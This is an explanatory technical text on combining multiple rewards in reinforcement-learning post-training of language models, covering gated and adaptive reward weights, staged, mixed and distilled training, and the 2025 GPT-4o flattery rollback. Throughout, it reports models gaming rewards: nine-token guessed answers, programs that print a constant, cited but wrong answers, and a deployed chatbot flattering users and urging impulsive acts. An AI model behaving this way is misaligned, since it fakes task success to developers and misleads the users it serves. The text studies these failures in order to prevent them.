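*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse on mathematics problems. The experiment used GRPO with three equally weighted rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format (a reasoning block, then an answer block) and one for length. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

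| Average reward | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 3 | 1.445 | 1.973 |
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length together, out of 2 | 1.187 | 1.883 |

Responses became much shorter over these steps, although the length reward was the same for 100 tokens as for 2,800. The likely reason is that a response that reaches the 3,000-token limit loses all three rewards, because it has no answer, never closes its answer block and is too long. Stopping early makes the format and length rewards nearly certain. Both therefore largely measured whether the response finished in time, and the sum counted this twice. After training, one model scored 94.4% on format and 94.2% on length.

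A reward for citations caused a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, rewarding correctness and well-supported citations equally. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, Llama 3.1 8B's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example from this kind of task, the answer in the passages was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never mentioned him.

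Combining rewards does not always do damage. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, the same Llama model improved on both scores. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 8.5% to 15.9% under the equal-weight sum, though it started too low to fall far.

### Adaptive weights

Yuan and colleagues propose recalculating the weights during training, so that a reward gets more weight when it lags behind the others, varies a lot or stops improving. Each reward i gets a priority:

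priority_i = shortfall_i × volatility_i × stagnation_i

where, with the settings they used for mathematics,

- shortfall_i = softplus(5 × (mean of all the rewards − mean of reward i))
- volatility_i = 1 + (standard deviation of reward i) / (mean of reward i)
- stagnation_i = softplus(−5 × recent change in the mean of reward i)

Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), is a smooth, positive function that grows with x. The means are running averages over recent batches. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is K × priority_i divided by the sum of all priorities, so the weights average 1.

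The figures from step 35 show the effect. If format and length each averaged 0.59 and nothing had changed recently, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.1 and the other two get about 0.46 each. A correct response that fails on format and length then earns about 2.1, while a wrong one that satisfies both earns about 0.9. With equal weights, the correct response would earn 1 and the wrong one 2.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on three mathematics tests. GDPO is the method from the previous section that normalises each reward separately.

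| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Adaptive weights brought accuracy back above its starting level, but format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with equal weights. Most of the drop was on hard problems, where more responses reached the limit. On AIME, only 43% of responses had the right format. The equal-weight model has a higher simple average across the three scores, 75.4 compared with 66.8, so adaptive weights are an improvement only for someone who cares most about accuracy.

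The third row shows that fixed weights can fail to enforce a priority. Accuracy has double the weight of the other rewards, but a correct response that fails on format and length earns 1.5, the same as a wrong response that satisfies both.

Each result comes from a single training run. The AIME test has only 30 problems, and although the model attempted each one 32 times, it always chose its most likely next token, so the repeats add little. Changing one setting at a time gave average accuracies from 54.5% to 60.7%. All were well above the 37.5% from equal weights, but the lowest were below the original model's 55.9%. The evidence that adaptive weights prevented the collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improved on the original model.

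### Why training favours the easier reward

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues prove that the easier reward takes over in a deliberately simple model of training. For one prompt, the language model can behave in three ways:

- It can do nothing useful and earn nothing.
- It can pursue the auxiliary reward, which it then always earns. With probability η it earns the primary reward as well.
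- It can pursue the primary reward. With probability η it earns both rewards. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

So η measures how compatible the two aims are, and ρ how reliably the model succeeds at the main task. With a plain sum, pursuing the auxiliary reward earns more on average by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the averages are 1.10 and 0.74, a difference of 0.36. The difference disappears only if the main task never fails or the two aims always go together.

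The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably, gives a higher score for earning one than for earning none, and never gives a lower score for earning both than for earning one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO eventually makes the model always pursue the auxiliary reward, even if it mostly pursued the primary one at first. The proof follows the average update, ignoring the noise of a real run, and doesn't establish how quickly this happens. One simulation with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8 took a million updates. The proof also assumes that pursuing the auxiliary reward always succeeds, which is much more realistic for brevity than for a demanding security test, for example.

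Such a run can look healthy at first. In a simulation where the model succeeded at 90% of its attempts on the main task, it began by pursuing the primary reward 45% of the time and the auxiliary reward 5% of the time. The primary reward's share grew at first, but the auxiliary reward's share then overtook it and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values a short answer as much as a correct one should accept the guesses. In the simple model, pursuing the auxiliary reward is worse only if ρ times the value of the primary reward exceeds the value of the auxiliary one. If correctness is worth nine times as much as brevity, pursuing brevity is worse whenever ρ is above 1/9.

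Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight offers little protection on hard prompts, because GRPO's normalisation often cancels the weight (see the previous section). Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight could be, relative to a primary weight of 1, before training went the wrong way. They assumed groups of eight responses in which no response earns both rewards.

| Success rate at the main task (ρ) | Safe weight if the model starts by mostly pursuing the primary reward | Safe weight if it starts by mostly pursuing the auxiliary reward |
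|---|---|---|
| 90% | anything below 1 | anything below 1 |
| 70% | up to 0.88 | up to 0.88 |
| 50% | up to 0.52 | up to 0.29 |
| 30% | up to 0.21 | none found |

At a success rate of 20%, even a weight of 0.001 failed from both starting points. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, and a single weight has to work for all of them. But the calculation treats every prompt separately, while a real model applies what it learns on easy prompts to hard ones. Small weights could therefore be safer than the table suggests, so the calculation needs to be checked against the experiments.

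### Short wrong answers and fast wrong programs

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens. They gave the model one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts. The gate is the formula from the previous section that rewards brevity only if the answer is correct.

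| Training | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

A nine-token response has room only for a final answer. When asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, a smaller Qwen model trained on the sum of the rewards gave only the answer 1. The same model trained with the gate worked through the problem and got the correct answer, 4.

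A developer who compared the model trained on the summed rewards only with the original model would have seen every measure improve. The original model used nearly all of its 512 tokens and often ran out before it answered, so even guessing did better. About a fifth of the guesses were right, which is also why training on the summed rewards produced more correct short responses than training on correctness alone. The failure is obvious only in comparison with the same model trained without the brevity reward, which reached 0.634, so anyone adding an auxiliary reward needs to run that comparison.

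The theorem does not cover taking the lower of the two rewards, because that rule gives no reward for brevity alone. The rule still led to guessing, since a long correct solution scores 0 while a guess scores 1 whenever it is right.

The collapse was also hard to reverse. One run increased the weight on brevity when fewer than half the responses were short and reduced it when more than half were. Once short answers took over, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, but the model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222 after training on correctness alone. It had presumably stopped writing the longer solutions that the correctness reward could have reinforced. Any method that adjusts weights therefore has to act before the old behaviour disappears. Penalising drift from the original model did not help. A weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.01) allowed the same collapse,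 and a strong one (a coefficient of 1) kept the model from learning much.

Results were more mixed for larger models and other model families. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a reward for staying under 512. With the plain sum, it fell to nine-token answers early on, recovered and then oscillated, ending at 57.9% accuracy. It reached 66.3% with the gate and 70.8% with the correctness reward alone. With the plain sum, Llama 3.1 8B learned to reason within a 128-token target and kept its accuracy at 55% or higher, not far below the 62.7% it reached with the gate.

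The programming experiments replaced brevity with speed. A program earned the speed reward if it used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time.

| Training | Pass@4, 1.7 billion parameters | Pass@4, 4 billion | Average running time, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.459 | 383 ms |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.593 | 486 ms |
| Sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.595 | 434 ms |

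Training on the summed rewards produced fast but wrong programs and left both models worse than before training. One program printed a constant without reading its input. Training with the gate produced programs that ran somewhat faster than those produced by training on correctness alone, and they were no less often correct. In one case, a model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

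The timing method probably made this collapse worse. The test software ran the large, slow input last, and only for programs that had passed every other test. It then measured speed by the slowest test that had run. A program that failed an early test was never timed on the input most likely to slow it down, so the speed reward was easier to earn with a wrong program than with a correct one. The brevity experiment doesn't have this flaw, so it is better evidence that combining sound rewards can cause the collapse.

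The brevity experiment also shows a weakness in the case for adaptive weights, because a rule that uses only scores doesn't account for which reward matters more. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the harder reward soon became the lagging one. In the brevity experiment, however, 4.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses were correct before training and only 1.1% were short. Brevity was therefore the lagging reward, and the shortfall term would at first have raised its weight.

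### Choosing which reward to trust

A gate requires the developer to choose the reward on which the others depend. Usually that is obvious. For cases where it isn't, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then trusting the reward that changed the model least. Joint training starts again from the original model. They measure the change on text that the trained copy writes:

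drift = average per token of ln(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original)

The idea is that a shortcut is usually something the original model almost never does, such as answering a hard problem in nine tokens, so a copy that always does it drifts a long way. For Qwen3-4B, training on brevity alone gave a drift of 4.18, compared with 1.01 for correctness. In all eight combinations of model and task, the method selected correctness, and the auxiliary reward caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness did.

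The scores depend on the text used to measure them. On text written by the original Qwen3-4B, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which would have reversed the choice. The original model hardly ever writes nine-token answers, so measurements on its text barely reflect how much more likely those answers have become.

Low drift shows that a behaviour was already familiar to the model, not that it is right. Suppose a model already refuses 40% of borderline requests and gives only 5% of them the careful, useful answer that the developer wants. In the simple model with three behaviours, a copy that always does one thing has a drift of ln(1/p), where p is how often the original did it. Always refusing gives a drift of 0.92 and always answering well gives 3.0, so the method would favour the reward for refusing. A broken grader that gave every response the same score would cause no drift, so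 the method would favour it most. The method also assumes that at least one of the rewards has no unusual shortcut, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true aim.

The short runs are worth doing even when the developer already knows which reward comes first. A developer who read the model's output after 300 steps of training on brevity alone would have noticed the nine-token answers before combining the rewards.

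### Whether normalising each reward prevents the collapse

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, saw accuracy fall early in training and then recover. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which also normalises each reward separately, and found that its answers collapsed to nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.217. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
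|---|---|---|---|
| Method | GDPO | GDPO | MO-GRPO |
| Models | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B |
| Length that earns the full reward | up to 4,000 tokens | up to 2,800 tokens | under 200 tokens |
| Longest response in training | 8,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Responses per group | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Result | early drop in accuracy, then recovery | accuracy 3.4 points below the original | bare guesses |

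The length limit is the most plausible explanation. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves enough room to solve many problems. Before training, 89% of Qwen3-4B's responses on the MATH problem set and 29% on AIME met that limit. With a limit of 200 tokens, the model could reliably earn the brevity reward only by giving up most of its reasoning.

Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, but their simulations of it are consistent with this. With a 90% success rate at the main task and groups of eight, MO-GRPO moved towards the auxiliary reward from every starting point only if η, the chance of satisfying both aims at once, was below 18%. Above that, the outcome depended on where the model started. At a success rate of 80%, the threshold rose to 49%. Separate normalisation can therefore protect the main task when the aims are often compatible and the model already succeeds most of the time,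 but hard problems with a tight limit meet neither condition.

Another difference is that GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch after adding the normalised rewards, while MO-GRPO uses the sum directly. Rescaling can't change which response in a group ranks highest, so it would not by itself make a long correct solution beat a short guess. But it does affect training stability, so MO-GRPO's collapse doesn't show whether GDPO would collapse too. Training one model with GDPO at limits of 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would show how much the limit matters.

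The two groups largely agree on the remedy. Liu and colleagues also recommend a gate on the length reward. Yuan and colleagues' results support using GDPO as a partial defence, since with equal weights it kept 15 points more accuracy than GRPO on the same task.

### A search agent with five rewards

The collapse can also take more than a thousand steps. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had five parts:

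- F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer
- a reward for grounding, meaning that the retrieved passages support the answer
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed commands to the tool

The training system added the five rewards with fixed weights, so a wrong answer could still earn credit for looking well researched. At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, responses grew until they hit the length limit and training broke down. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416. The drop in accuracy was visible only on the held-out questions,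 and it began at least 300 steps before the first breakdown.

The repair was a gradual gate:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the part in brackets comes to 0.4. A completely wrong answer then earns 0 instead of 0.4, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.62, and a fully correct one earns 1.29. Partly correct answers still get some credit for good searching, so the model can learn from them before it is often right. But the gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, and three of the four auxiliary parts are penalties. A model that makes twenty pointless searches and then answers wrongly is not penalised for the searches.

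Verma reports that a later run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, so the gate seems to have improved the results without being the only protection against collapse. A run trained on F1 alone, with no auxiliary rewards, made a large number of useless searches and collapsed by about step 600. The best version also used a technique for keeping the model's responses varied, and two larger evaluations of it gave conflicting averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The case therefore describes the failure clearly but is weak evidence of how much a gate helps.

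The book also describes four attempts to normalise the rewards separately, using a method it calls GDPO, which differs from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None beat the gated sum, which Verma attributes to correlations between the rewards, since an agent that searches well tends to have better-grounded answers and higher search costs. But one of the four runs crashed and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about separate normalisation in general.

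### When no response can satisfy both aims

In the brevity and search cases, some good responses would have earned every reward. But when two aims truly conflict, no response can satisfy both, however the rewards are combined.

Li and colleagues deliberately built two such conflicts. In one, the second reward favoured negative final answers, although only about 5% of the mathematics problems had one. In the other, it favoured programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in their tests managed. When the rewards were summed, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers almost every time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. The gate restored pass@4 to 0.632, about the same as training on correctness alone, and reduced the share of negative answers to 4.1%. The gate had made the second reward irrelevant in this case, but when the second reward was for brevity, the gate nearly tripled the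 share of responses that were both correct and short.

The negative-answer experiments also showed that a conflict between rewards can appear late in training. The 30-billion-parameter model matched correctness-only training for most of the run before its accuracy fell to 4.4%. Using a small weight did not reliably prevent collapse. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers did little harm to Qwen3-4B, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed at every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5.

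A developer can tell the two problems apart by collecting reference solutions and many responses from a model trained on the primary reward alone, then counting how many satisfy both aims for each prompt. If most prompts have at least one, the aims are compatible and a gate should help. If even expert solutions fail the second check, the developer should relax or drop it. Adaptive weights would be a poor choice in that case because they could keep adding weight to a reward that cannot improve.

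A length limit that suits an easy problem may rule out any sound solution to a hard one. Li and colleagues tested a 128-token target on two Llama models. Both models reached 76.6% accuracy when rewarded only for correctness, and every method that shortened the responses scored lower. With the gate, accuracy was 65.7% for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger one. The developer then has to decide whether shorter answers are worth losing about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.

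## One training run, a sequence of runs or separate specialist models

The conflicts so far arose because several rewards scored the same response, but many rewards apply to different prompts. An answer check scores solutions to mathematics problems, a test suite scores programs, and a compliance grader scores responses to requests for investment advice. Before choosing a formula for combining rewards, a developer can therefore decide which ones need to share a training run.

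A developer has to train for passing tests, brevity and policy compliance in the same run if the same coding answer must satisfy all three. For skills that apply to different prompts, the developer can train them together, train them one after another, or train a separate model for each and then combine the models.

### Mixed training

In mixed training, the developer includes prompts from every area in each batch and assigns each prompt the rewards that suit it. GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so the training system never adds a mathematics score to a politeness score. The rewards still affect each other, because every update changes the same parameters. The share of prompts from each area acts much like a weight on that area's rewards.

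DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage. For reasoning and agent tasks, the model received a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a grader scored responses against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek chose a single stage to balance performance across these areas and avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when later training changes the parameters they depend on.

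*Nemotron 3 Super* gives a similar reason for training on all its checkable tasks at once: each update then reflects the full range of tasks, which helps prevent the model from getting worse at any one of them. But NVIDIA moved software engineering into a separate stage. Software engineering responses take far longer to generate and need more context, so they would have held up every mixed batch.

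### Staged training

Staged training gives each skill its own run, which starts from the model that the previous run produced. At NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters this way. After a round of imitation, the stages were:

1. Human preferences. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.
2. Instruction following. A program checked requirements such as word limits. For models that always reason before answering, a gate added the reward model's score only if the response passed.
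3. Mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and switching languages in the reasoning −1.
4. Programming. The reward was pass-all.
5. Repairs to real software. The reward was mostly another language model's estimate of how closely the repair matched the programmers' own.

Speed was again one reason to separate the stages, since a rule can check a mathematical answer much faster than a sandbox can run a program. Separate stages also let the team choose a length limit and other settings for each skill. The team trained general skills first so that this training wouldn't overwrite the specialised ones. Preference training also made responses less wordy, which left more room for reasoning in the later stages.

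The team tested the models after every stage. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| After | Instruction following (IFEval) | Human preference (ArenaHard) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Preferences | 45.5 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
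| Instruction following | 83.3 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.7 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Programming | 83.1 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 83.7 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

Preference training lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues mainly attribute the drop to prompts that resembled those in the test and a reward model that favoured qualities people like over strict limits. The next stage more than made up the loss, but it lowered the preference score by 3.6 points, and that score never returned to its peak. A program that checks for "a summary within 300 words" gives full reward even to a terrible summary of 200 words. No stage after that lowered any score in the table by more than 2.3 points.

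Wang and colleagues offer several explanations for such limited forgetting. The model trains on its own responses, so it keeps producing old behaviours, and these persist as long as they still earn rewards. Many rewards also overlap. Less repetition, for example, helps almost everywhere. The team also kept mathematics out of the preference stage, because including it had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2% in an early experiment. These explanations are sensible, but the mathematics stage has no reward for pleasant conversation, so that skill lasts only if the mathematics updates don't damage it. The team accepts that sharply conflicting rewards, such as brevity and detailed reasoning, could still cause forgetting.

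The best order depends on the model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved instruction-following training to the start of the sequence, because it could lower preference scores, while their new preference training barely affected instruction following. They then trained multiple-choice science, tool calls and structured output together, and saw no scores fall. They trained on long documents in a separate stage because adding other prompts to that stage lowered unrelated scores. It seems developers have to test whether two skills can share a run.

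Even this order did not prevent all losses. Training on checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training for one objective after another can cause earlier skills to decline cumulatively. One remedy is to mix some old prompts into the new stage. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), CompassMax-V3-Thinking's developers kept medium and hard problems from the previous phase when they added e-commerce and tool use to its training. NVIDIA and GLM-5's developers instead used earlier versions of their models as teachers, a method also used to combine specialist models.

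### Averaging the weights of specialists

In specialist training, the developer makes several copies of one model and trains each on its own prompts and rewards, but usually wants a single model in the end.

The cheapest way to combine them is arithmetic on their parameters, also called weights (a different thing from the weights on rewards). Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared starting model and θ_i those of specialist i. Training changed them by τ_i = θ_i − θ₀. The merged model is

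θ_merged = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

With λ = 1/N, this is the plain average of the specialists. "Rewarded soups", a method from 2023, averaged models trained on different rewards so a developer could choose the balance between rewards after training instead of before.

Averaging the specialist models' parameters dilutes each skill. If the coding specialist raised one parameter from 1.00 to 1.10 and four other specialists left it unchanged, the average would be 1.02, which keeps a fifth of the change. Adding the specialists' changes together and scaling the sum by λ = 0.6 would give 1.06. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared merging methods on five specialists based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The starting model averaged 48.0 across nine benchmarks, and the plain average of the specialists reached only 53.7. Methods that scale the changes differently or resolve conflicts between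 them reached 60.2 to 61.0.

Adding up the changes works as well as it does partly because they hardly overlap, so they don't cancel each other, though they don't help each other either. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the changes in five specialists, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.02 for mathematics and science in the smaller of two models, and at most 0.0023 in absolute value for any pair that included instruction following or tool use.

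### Teaching one model from several specialists

The other way to combine specialists is on-policy distillation, which trains a single student model on its own responses, with the specialists as teachers. ("Policy" here means the model in training.) When the student responds to a coding prompt, the coding specialist calculates the probability of each possible next token at every position in the response. The update then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. Responses to mathematics prompts go to the mathematics specialist instead.

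The loss adds up the disagreement over all positions t in the response:

loss = Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. The loss is zero when p and q are equal everywhere. Suppose that at one point in a program the student gives "return" 80% and "if" 20%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The disagreement at that point is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

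A version that needs less compute computes ln(q/p) only for the token the student wrote and uses it as that token's advantage. In the example, "return" gets −0.47 and "if" gets +0.92. Each token therefore gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO. The student can also learn from one response per prompt, because it doesn't need a group for comparison.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training more than ten specialist models, each by imitation and then by GRPO, with prompts and rewards for its area. DeepSeek then combined them by distillation, which replaced V3.2's mixed training stage. The distillation compares the full set of token probabilities because a version that used fewer computing resources was noisy and often made training unstable. According to DeepSeek, distillation avoids the performance losses that often come with merging weights or mixed training. For V3.2, DeepSeek had presented mixed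 training as the way to avoid forgetting.

Other developers have also trained separate specialists and then distilled them into one model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes imitation, then training specialists with reinforcement learning, then distilling them into a student that matched or beat the best teacher in most areas. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixed stage followed by twelve specialists and distillation. *P²-MOPD* (2026) lists NVIDIA and Kimi among the developers that have used the method.

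Earlier saved versions of a model can also serve as its teachers. In *GLM-5*, they teach the final model on prompts from the stages they came from. Yang and colleagues did this midway through their sequence. Their mathematics teacher was the model from before any reinforcement learning, a sign of how much the later stages could weaken mathematical ability. On difficult ArenaHard prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training reached 80.7 in 160. However, the 52 steps don't include the preference training that one of the teachers had already received.

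Distillation works less well when the student and teacher favour different next tokens, because the teacher's guidance is then harder to use, as *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains. In the experiments of *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical teachers trained by imitation. Starting the student from the specialists' merged weights helped. In models that handle both images and text, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) found that merging closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the teachers before any distillation. Developers can therefore merge the specialists first and then distil from them into the merged model.

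### What the direct comparisons found

Most developers report only the arrangement they chose. Wu and colleagues compared three arrangements with the same data and specialists, using Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They covered mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and tool use. The row for specialists gives each specialist's score in its own area. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, and the totals include the time spent training specialists for methods that need them.

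| Arrangement | Average, 4B | IFBench, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B | GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 14.6 | none |
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 5,220 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 5,220 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 3,042 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 5,960 |

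The methods have similar average scores but differ more on individual skills. Mixed training was best at mathematics on the larger model, where it beat the specialist with about a third fewer mathematics prompts because training on science and programming problems also improved mathematics. Instruction following, which made up 19% of the mixed prompts, did not benefit from the other tasks in this way. On IFBench, a test of precise instructions, mixed training scored 5 to 9 points below the specialist. Merging kept only about 60% of the specialist's gain on that test. Distillation kept nearly all of it but did not beat its teachers on average, which is unsurprising because the loss rewards only agreement with them.

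Under distillation, a specialist's forgetting outside its own area does little harm to the student. The 4-billion-parameter instruction specialist lost 9.8 points on tool use, yet the student matched the tool-use specialist, which was its teacher for tool-use prompts. Wu and colleagues also tested factual recall and long documents, which the training did not cover, and found no loss under any of the three arrangements.

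*To Mix or To Merge* found a similar result on compute. Mixed training averaged 61.2 across the nine benchmarks, against 61.6 for distillation, but took 58.3% of the GPU-hours. However, mixed training made the model much worse at judging whether its own answers were correct after reading the full reasoning. The average score on this task was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 81.0 after distillation and 58.1 after mixed training. A developer who uses the model as its own grader, as DeepSeek does, should check for this. The result comes from one small model, so it may not hold for others.

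Neither comparison includes staged training or a reward for compliance with a company's rules. The evidence for staged training comes from reports such as NVIDIA's, which show that a sequence of runs can work but not that it beats the alternatives. For compliance, the nearest substitute is instruction following, and its losses under mixing and merging are a reason for caution.

### Finding a faulty reward and changing one skill

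Specialists make a faulty reward easier to find. If a model trained only on coding rewards starts writing code that works only on the test cases, the coding reward is the likely cause. In a mixed run, the cause could be any of the rewards or the proportions of the prompts. Testing after each stage of a sequence gives some of the same benefit. NVIDIA's scores, for example, showed that the drop in instruction following happened during preference training. These advantages are inferred from how the arrangements work, and neither comparison deliberately introduced a faulty reward to measure them.

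Distillation can also hide a specialist's faults. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, no verifier scores the student, so if the coding teacher special-cases tests, the student learns to do the same. A student can also pick up a teacher's habits of style. The developer needs to inspect each specialist before distilling from it.

Later changes take less compute with specialist models. By a rough calculation from the GPU-hours in *To Mix or To Merge*, retraining the instruction-following specialist takes 1,180 GPU-hours and repeating the distillation takes 1,452, together about a quarter of the 10,051 for a new mixed run. For the coding specialist, the total is about 7,900, so the saving is much smaller. Merging the specialists instead of distilling them takes only minutes. In a staged sequence, the developer has to repeat every stage after the one that changed, or add the new training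 at the end and risk damaging the other skills.

Compliance is hard to treat as a separate specialty because it overlaps with the others. A request for malware, for example, is also a coding request. If it goes to a coding teacher that was rewarded only for passing tests, the student learns to write the malware. To prevent this, either every specialist needs the compliance reward, combined with its other rewards as in a single run, or the training system must send risky requests to a teacher trained to handle them.

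For a team without existing specialists, mixed training is the sensible starting point because it costs least and lets related skills help each other. The team can then move a skill into its own stage if its responses are too slow for the shared batches, or train a specialist for a skill that still lags after getting a larger share of the prompts.

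## When a reward changes behaviour outside its task

A developer can't restrict a reward's effects to the prompts that receive it, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all its responses. This is useful when training on programming also improves the model's mathematics, but it can spread behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

Behaviours that fit any prompt spread most easily. Rewarding the model for answering 12 to "3 × 4" barely helps it with "5 × 5", because the right answer is different. If the same phrase earned the reward on both problems, rewarding it on one would also reinforce it on the other. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied this with small multiplication problems and found that correct responses were almost unrelated from prompt to prompt, unlike a leaked string that earned reward on all of them. Flattery also works with almost any request, as do some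 ways of cheating with almost any test.

Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote. A habit can therefore outlive the reward that caused it.

### A reward for pleasing users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

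OpenAI's ChatGPT update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even when the primary reward is not at fault. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when feedback reaches a third of the weight, so small increases in its weight can have little effect until one crosses that point.

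OpenAI's checks missed the model's flattery. Its automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm a malicious user might cause. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it didn't require new models to pass a test for flattery before release.

The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that the new reward used. A model trained to win approval would do well on it, so the trial was a poor check on whether training had given approval too much weight.

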